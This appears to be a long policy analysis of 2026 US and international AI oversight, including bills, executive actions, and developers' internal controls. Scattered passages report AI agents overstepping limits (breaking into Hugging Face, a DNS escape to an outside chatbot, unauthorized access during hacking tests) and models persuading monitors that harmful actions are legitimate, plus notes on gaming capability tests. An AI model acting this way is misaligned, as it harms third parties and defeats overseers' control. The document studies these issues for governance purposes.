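Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. It does not forbid them to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. Commerce could therefore impose an export license requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also denies everyone any right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer.

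Lawyers who advise technology companies saw early that the order might expand. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but contains "significant institutional architecture," and calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes continuity more, since the government had already relied on voluntary evaluations and partnerships. Both readings fit the text. Whether the order would expand depended on how officials treated a company that did not volunteer, and the Anthropic case soon gave developers some evidence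 of that.

### Cooperation under threat

The timing suggests that the threat contributed to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic and 36 days before the framework was due, so it was responding to a request before the procedure was finished. Even so, the GPT-5.6 release and the partial return of Mythos 5 on the same day both resembled the sequence in the executive order, with selected partners getting access first and everyone else later. Within a month of the executive order's signing, two competing companies were releasing their strongest models in stages, although neither Congress nor any agency had adopted a rule requiring it.

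The framework is also hard to ignore because its tests are classified, so a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model crosses the threshold. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", but a company that wants certainty has to approach the government, and in doing so it starts to take part in the framework.

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems creates a target for hackers. A company might accept these drawbacks in return for closer cooperation with defense agencies, and after June it also had to consider what could happen if it didn't take part.

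The administration has not published the framework. In October, Conner pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

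Classifying the tests makes sense, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But officials could disclose the framework's basic terms, including who decides, how long a review lasts and what happens if they object, without revealing anything about the tests. Conner's last question also matters outside the United States. If the framework does restrict sharing, Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on developers' cooperation, might lose early access to American models under terms it could not read.

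Voluntary promises accumulated through the autumn. On September 29, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, which left the accord as the only one of the three measures available immediately.

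Promises like these can become binding without any new law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that publicly promises a safety test and then skips it may face a claim that it deceived its customers, even though no law required the test.

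Critics of the voluntary approach doubt that this is enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote that companies' transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. Their complaint is well founded for audits and disclosure, where the companies choose the terms, but it fits the June events less well. In June the government got almost everything it asked for, and it had set most of the terms that nobody could check.

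### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

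This deadline goes further than the June framework in two ways. It requires developers to act by a set date, while the framework offers them a procedure they may use. The framework also covers a particular model shortly before its release, whereas an outside auditor can examine how a company works all year, including how it handles research models it never intends to release, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

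As with financial audits, a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that reports only to the developer tells the public little. A deadline a few weeks away also favors the few evaluators that already have staff and contracts. Still, once every large developer has an auditor, a later law requiring one will meet much less resistance, so the deadline may have more lasting effects than the framework.

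The choice of Clayton also matters. The executive order made the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for the tests and the framework, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. With the SI Force, the executive branch has again put intelligence officials near the center of AI oversight. These agencies understand hacking and can protect secrets, but they are used to working without public comment or published reasons, so an oversight system that develops inside them will tend to work the same way.

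### Whether this is already licensing

Under a *licensing regime*, a developer needs official approval to release a model or, in stricter versions, to train one. Conner's title calls the current arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe a Senate bill that would require approval before release as a formal version of the administration's existing approach.

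The administration's executive order disclaims licensing, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Trump has taken the same position abroad. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The administration has the better legal case. The order does not require developers to seek approval, and a developer that ignored the framework would not violate the order. The Commerce Department's license requirement in June covered only exports and foreign access, and it did not last.

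The evidence suggests that the framework is not voluntary in practice. One developer lost its model after officials objected, and the next complied when they asked. A developer planning a release would be reckless to assume that the government's consent is optional. But two cases from one month are too few to describe a whole system, and both concerned hacking. The NSA tests only for hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous for another reason might be released without anyone asking for a delay. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer releasing a covered model over officials' objections and facing no consequences.

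"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the government's power over the largest American developers, but "discretionary veto" would be more accurate, because developers lack the procedural protections that licensing usually provides. Someone who applies for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by some date, get reasons for a refusal, and appeal. A developer in the current system can count on none of these, so formal licensing would in some respects be gentler on developers. A developer that agrees to a request may also have nothing to challenge, because American courts generally review an agency's final decisions and a company that cooperates never receives one.

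### Three bills in Congress

By early December legislators had three serious proposals for replacing this arrangement. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte had put forward in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

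Hashim and colleagues find that all three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in early December 2026 | Bipartisan discussion draft | Senate bill | Revised House bill |
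| Who evaluates models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Main point of control | Before deployment, including use inside the company | Before release | Blocking of models found dangerous |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government |
| Safety standards | Set by the government and binding | Approval required for each advanced model | No binding federal standards |

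The MONITOR Act is closest to what the administration already does, but it would make the requirement explicit in statute. Schiff's September argument for legislation also began from a voluntary practice. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law should require them at all of them. Such a law would be the last step from stopgap to statute, because it would turn a practice that some companies accepted into a duty for every company.

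The SAFE draft goes well beyond any stopgap. Its evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally, a stage that rules triggered by public release miss. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. CAISI, the Commerce testing body, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. The draft would let officials regulate how fast a company develops its next model, whereas an export control can only stop a finished model from reaching foreigners.

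The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers based on their spending on AI research and development, according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Spending is a cruder measure of danger than a capability test, but it avoids some of the trouble with the EU's computing threshold, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method stays covered unless it also cuts its budget.

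The July version defined four kinds of "critical safety incident": outsiders accessing a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of these require no harm. It adds that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft law, and that large developers would be listed in a public registry.

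Under the shorter deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within three days instead of taking at least 29, provided the breach counted as a loss of control and the 72 hours ran from discovery. But it would have reported to an American official, so Australia would have learned of the breach sooner only if that official passed the news on.

Under the July version, the new Commerce official would license the independent verification organizations, which would assess the developers. This saves the government from recruiting a large technical staff, but brings back the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they examine. The drafters evidently saw this problem, because the bill required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

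All three bills would also put the main regulator in a civilian department, whereas the president's order and the SI Force relied heavily on intelligence agencies. The July FRONTIER text required that regulator to publish draft rules and take comments, a step Commerce skipped in June.

How much any of these bills improves on the June letter will also depend on how long a blocking order lasts and where a developer can appeal it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process. The 2018 procurement law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic provides for written findings and court review, which are a reasonable minimum. An expiry date would add a check that the 2018 law lacks.

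None of the bills is close to passing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not enacted. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The stopgap may also make him less interested in signing, because his officials can already stop a model by letter and a statute would attach conditions to that power.

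A new statute could even leave the government with less power than it has now. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The baseline for this comparison moved quickly, since before June few people would have thought of the power to withdraw an American model as something a new law could take away.

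### The 18-month gap in the SAFE draft

The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. Most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills but call this delay its biggest problem.

Stopgaps can turn into standing rules for practical reasons. A halting order needs only an official, a finding and a letter, while binding standards need a regulator that does not exist yet, tests that experts accept and a public comment period. Evaluators who will work inside AI companies have to be recruited in competition with those companies and cleared to see valuable secrets.

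But the delay applies to the measures that would help the secretary decide when to use the emergency power. Jacobs' office describes that power as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For a year and a half, the secretary would have to apply that standard without most of the measures meant to make it specific. The June dispute would have been difficult to resolve under this standard too, because the two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Government evaluators inside the company might have settled that question in a few days.

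The draft would still be a clear improvement on the June letter during those 18 months. Officials would use a power Congress wrote for dangerous AI models, with a legal test that a developer could dispute, and would not have to pretend that the problem was foreign access.

The gap matters more because of when the next president takes office. If the bill became law after July 20, 2027, the 18 months would end after the inauguration on January 20, 2029, and the present administration would hold the halting power for the rest of its term while most of the other measures were still pending. The first standards could also easily describe models that developers had already replaced, because the effective input to the newest models would grow roughly 40- to 60-fold in 18 months at the rates the Centre for Future Generations cites.

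Congress could shorten much of the wait. The July FRONTIER text allowed 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of auditors. Those rules are easier to write than safety standards, but the shorter deadline suggests that not everything needs a year and a half. Incident reporting needs even less preparation, because some states already require it of large developers. CAISI already tests models and could issue interim standards based on that work. Congress could reasonably bring these measures forward and keep the long delay for the ones that depend on new science.

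### States and other governments

State legislatures have already written AI rules into law, while Congress is still debating its own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviews laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting enacted in California, New York and Illinois. California may soon go much further. On December 7 its lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The SAFE draft would permit automated AI research until CAISI restricted it, whereas a moratorium would require developers to stop until the state decided otherwise.

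Whether such laws survive depends on Congress. All three bills above would leave stronger state laws in place. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years after enactment. The act would start by removing rules that already work, and the country would depend on federal agencies to have replacements ready.

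China's government also proposed export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, on October 16, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is what the American order of June 12 restricted. It also exempts technology that is already public. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model that the developer was not free to install abroad. China's interim measure also binds companies before the permanent one exists. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

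Britain is starting with international principles. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. An agreement among governments as far apart as the United States and China would be valuable but will probably take a long time. Until Parliament acts, the AI Security Institute will still be unable to block a release it considers unsafe.

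Australia has taken the most conventional route, a review followed by legislation. A law written after a review is likely to be better than one written in the week of the incident. But OpenAI and its models are in the United States, so an Australian law will help only to the extent that Australia can get a foreign company to report promptly and act on what it finds.

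## How developers rebuild oversight of themselves

Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it, and no government has staff watching a frontier model as it trains. Much of the practical oversight therefore happens inside the companies, under rules they write themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote those rules in 2026. Some of the changes are substantial, but their value depends partly on whether a company can reverse them on its own, which it may want to do when a safeguard becomes expensive or a competitor pulls ahead.

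### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI halted parts of its research three times between July and October. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it suspended research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. As of August 18, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

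Another reason, besides the break-in, was the hacking ability of Astra, a model OpenAI was developing. On August 7 OpenAI had determined that this ability might be "Critical", and by September 1 it was sure enough to say so in its *Path to Astra*. *Path to Astra* says the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so it covers the research models that release-based rules miss.

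The third pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent practicing search tasks exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the timeline. OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

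Detection had improved a lot since July, when OpenAI's alarm came only after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. Containment had improved less. An agent still reached the internet, although OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its network so that no single compromise would open a path there. The response was also slow. Under the August rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority, but two and a half hours is a long time for an agent to have even limited internet access.

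OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. No outsider had to agree that the company had fixed the problem. The pauses were costly, and they were probably useful because engineers rebuilt systems while the models were idle. But they don't commit OpenAI to pausing next time.

### Offline training and the 35-second halt

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI announced a more permanent change in October. The following month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now handles a model in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

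During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. It restricts each model's permissions, runs the model's work on virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers so that engineers can find the weaknesses first.

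OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter before release than after. Research models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves a vast number of actions that nobody reviews one by one.

In the second stage, employees use the model for ordinary work, and it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before granting this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its behavior. Outside organizations test only the most capable models, and they do so later, before public release. Outsiders therefore have the smallest formal role in the review before a model gains access to OpenAI's own systems, although an accident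 there could damage the tools the company uses to oversee everything else.

OpenAI can also stop research jobs from one place, using a system called Control Room. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates the system's announcement to November 9. A job's models stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The halt acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The delay occurs because those servers briefly store their permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too, which is the right default for an emergency shutdown system.

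The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In September, people took 18 minutes to start looking at the problem and more than two hours to stop it. Control Room can shorten only the part after the decision, so it needs clear rules about who may give an order and how much evidence they need.

OpenAI could weaken any of these controls. Control Room should cost little to maintain now that it exists, but monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. If competition tightens, a manager looking for savings would probably start with monitoring, by sampling fewer runs or using cheaper monitors. METR found gaps in the company's internal monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

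OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions and is probably the strongest internal check, since executives cannot simply overrule it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, and says OpenAI will update the document as its processes and the rules change. OpenAI can lower the standards in that document by itself, but California requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

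### Safety cases and METR's October review

During its September pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Regulators and operators use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigor of older industries, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

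Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what such an argument looks like. Its section on misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, relies on several claims. Models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. Severe misalignment that appears in all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and the kind that appears only in certain situations has low expected harm. If some of these claims are wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from the models it had on July 15, 2026, was low.

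This format lets a critic challenge a particular step, as METR did in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about why. The reviewers thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were working well. They were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

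The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) summarizes METR's objections in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade its monitoring. METR replied that the benchmark leaves out some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and that models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Some of those incidents also looked like the situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had considered unlikely. METR recommended that Anthropic test the whole monitoring system against simulated attacks and add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's own safety decisions.

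The disagreement about reasons matters more than the agreement about risk, because safety that comes from limited ability disappears as ability grows, while good safeguards may still work for the next model. An outsider who read only Anthropic's conclusion would not know which kind of safety it described.

METR's access for this review was modest. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither. The internal version still contained examples of worrying behavior that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

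### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun working this way. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. But it can show the evidence to people the public has reason to trust and let them publish their conclusions. OpenAI announced a similar program a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

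| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | A secure on-site environment, within a scope agreed with each organization |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
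| Publication | Evaluators need no approval | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Only in categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| What keeps it going | A contract and public promises, no statute | Agreements and public promises, no statute |

Anthropic's arrangement gives broader access, while OpenAI's involves more organizations with different specialties. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because METR takes part in both arrangements and a leak to a competitor would be damaging, and partly because it considers the information rarely relevant to risk. It has also separated the six evaluators from the rest of METR.

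METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic defines, according to 春夏冬. Evaluators at the lowest level see only what Anthropic chooses for a narrow inquiry and need its approval to publish. At the middle level, they learn more, can publish without approval, and can comment on whether any redactions were justified. METR has the same publishing rights but can see much more, including how Anthropic trains its models.

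The value of those rights depends heavily on what Anthropic redacts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just a few categories fixed in advance. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

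More access thus led to a less complete public record than in October, when Anthropic had stronger legal rights over the text but did not use them. This isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because an evaluator who sees more will come across more real trade secrets, and a safety-minded company should not spread techniques for speeding up AI research. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot see that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment about how to interpret it.

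METR again used its position to disagree publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic defines that threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. Its August report lists an updated threshold for research automation among the policy changes since the previous report. Updating a threshold is sensible if the old one was badly designed, but when a company can change a threshold as its models approach it, someone outside the company needs to keep track of the earlier versions.

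Outside evaluators can also be useful before they publish anything, because preparing material for them can lead a developer to find gaps in its own reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which led it to the fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no further cases as serious.

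Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close socially to AI company employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses such ties and shares a research center with some AI lab staff. Financial auditors must follow stricter rules about personal relationships. OpenAI's program includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help somewhat.

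Gyges is right about authority, because METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the state, and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR's reviews still show that an evaluator without authority can find errors and publish conclusions unwelcome to the company. Such reviews are useful, though they are closer to the work of a journalist with good access than to that of a regulator.

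Ending the arrangement would at least attract attention. In the September accord with the White House, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the Super Intelligence Force's auditor deadline adds pressure. Neither the accord nor the deadline seems to require METR specifically or anything like employee access, so a company could probably comply with a much narrower contract.

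Funding is a further weakness. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. METR is expected to use its own money for a trial, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work because the pooled or government fund Anthropic would prefer does not exist. Congress could create such a fund fairly cheaply, which would make it harder for a developer to punish an unwelcome report.

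### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. This was the best-known example of a developer binding itself in advance. In February 2026 the company revised the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer study the newest models or influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic also argued that tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that no company can achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy put more weight on disclosure, including the regular risk reports that METR now reviews.

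The argument about competitors is strong for some dangers. If several companies are about to release models that can help build a weapon, one company's absence makes little difference. The argument is much weaker for accidents that a developer's own models cause. When OpenAI suspended research runs after the Hugging Face break-in, it removed that particular danger regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise to stop when it cannot contain or monitor its own models. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a leading developer can withstand a pause of a couple of weeks, but they are little evidence of whether it could withstand one of a year.

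On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

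People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any remedy. Mowshowitz (2026) seems fairer in arguing, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. The criticism of the February decision is hard to dismiss in one respect. Anthropic removed its most demanding promise before any outsider could hold the company to it, and its newer commitments, including those on evaluators, rest on the same kind of voluntary policy.

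### A shared limit on capability

Developers could avoid the competition problem by accepting the same limits. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

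One of the suggested yardsticks is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is continuous and takes little compute to measure, and developers can calculate it early in training, before they know what else a model can do. OpenAI has published how its scores have changed over time and proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

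Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

Companies usually game tests to make a model look better, but here they would want it to look worse. Suppose a developer made its model put half of its probability on meaningless strings at every step. Each correct token would get half its former probability, so perplexity would double. The model's ranking of sensible answers would not change, and the developer could filter out the nonsense in normal use. An inspector with access to the model would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering choices.

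Even honestly reported perplexity scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same probability, e⁻⁴⁰, they predict it equally well. But a model that divides the passage into 20 tokens has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while one that divides it into 25 has a perplexity of e¹·⁶, or about 5.0. Developers could solve this by measuring prediction per character.

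Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning seems the most serious. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity would not restrict this training. OpenAI had counted frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work because they combine advanced models with tools and network access, and it paused this training in August. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the work that most needs restraint. Adding tests of how long and how independently a model can work would reduce the problem, but those tests are slower and have their own loopholes.

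A shared limit would be harder for one company to change than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has adopted so far, because competitors would notice and could demand the same exemption. But any signatory could still leave, and the others would then have the same reason Anthropic cited in February for giving up restraint. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that pacing AI development will take government intervention as well as collective action by developers. The growth limits in the SAFE draft would provide some of that.

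## Why control gathers in the hands of developers

Even if Congress enacted those limits, a developer's own engineers would have to apply them. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and a law, contract or charter can grant it to anyone. *Technical control* is the ability to run, change, copy, restrict or stop an AI system, and it belongs to whoever has the files, the chips and the skill to use them. A government can claim formal authority over a model quickly but needs much longer to acquire technical control, and a capability jump usually leaves more of that control with the company that built the model.

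### The levers over an AI system

Who has technical control over a model depends mostly on whether its developer keeps the weights to itself (a *closed* model) or lets anyone download them (an *open-weight* model).

| Lever | What the holder can do | Who holds it for a closed model | Who holds it for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the model and run it elsewhere | The developer | Anyone who downloads them |
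| Computing power | Decide how many copies run, and on what work | The developer and the cloud companies that supply it | Whoever runs a copy |
| User access | Admit, limit or refuse users | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company that resells the model | Whoever runs a copy |
| Training and model specification | Shape how the model behaves | The developer | The developer at first, then anyone who retrains a copy |
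| Updates | Replace the version people use | The developer | Whoever runs a copy |
| Monitoring | See what the model does, and for whom | The developer, and some customers for their own use | Whoever runs a copy |
| Shutdown | Stop the model | The developer, or a cloud company by cutting off its chips | Each operator for its own copy, and nobody for all of them |

A model's weights matter most for controlling it, because someone who has them and enough computing power can take over most of the other means of control by retraining the model, removing the monitoring or letting in new users.

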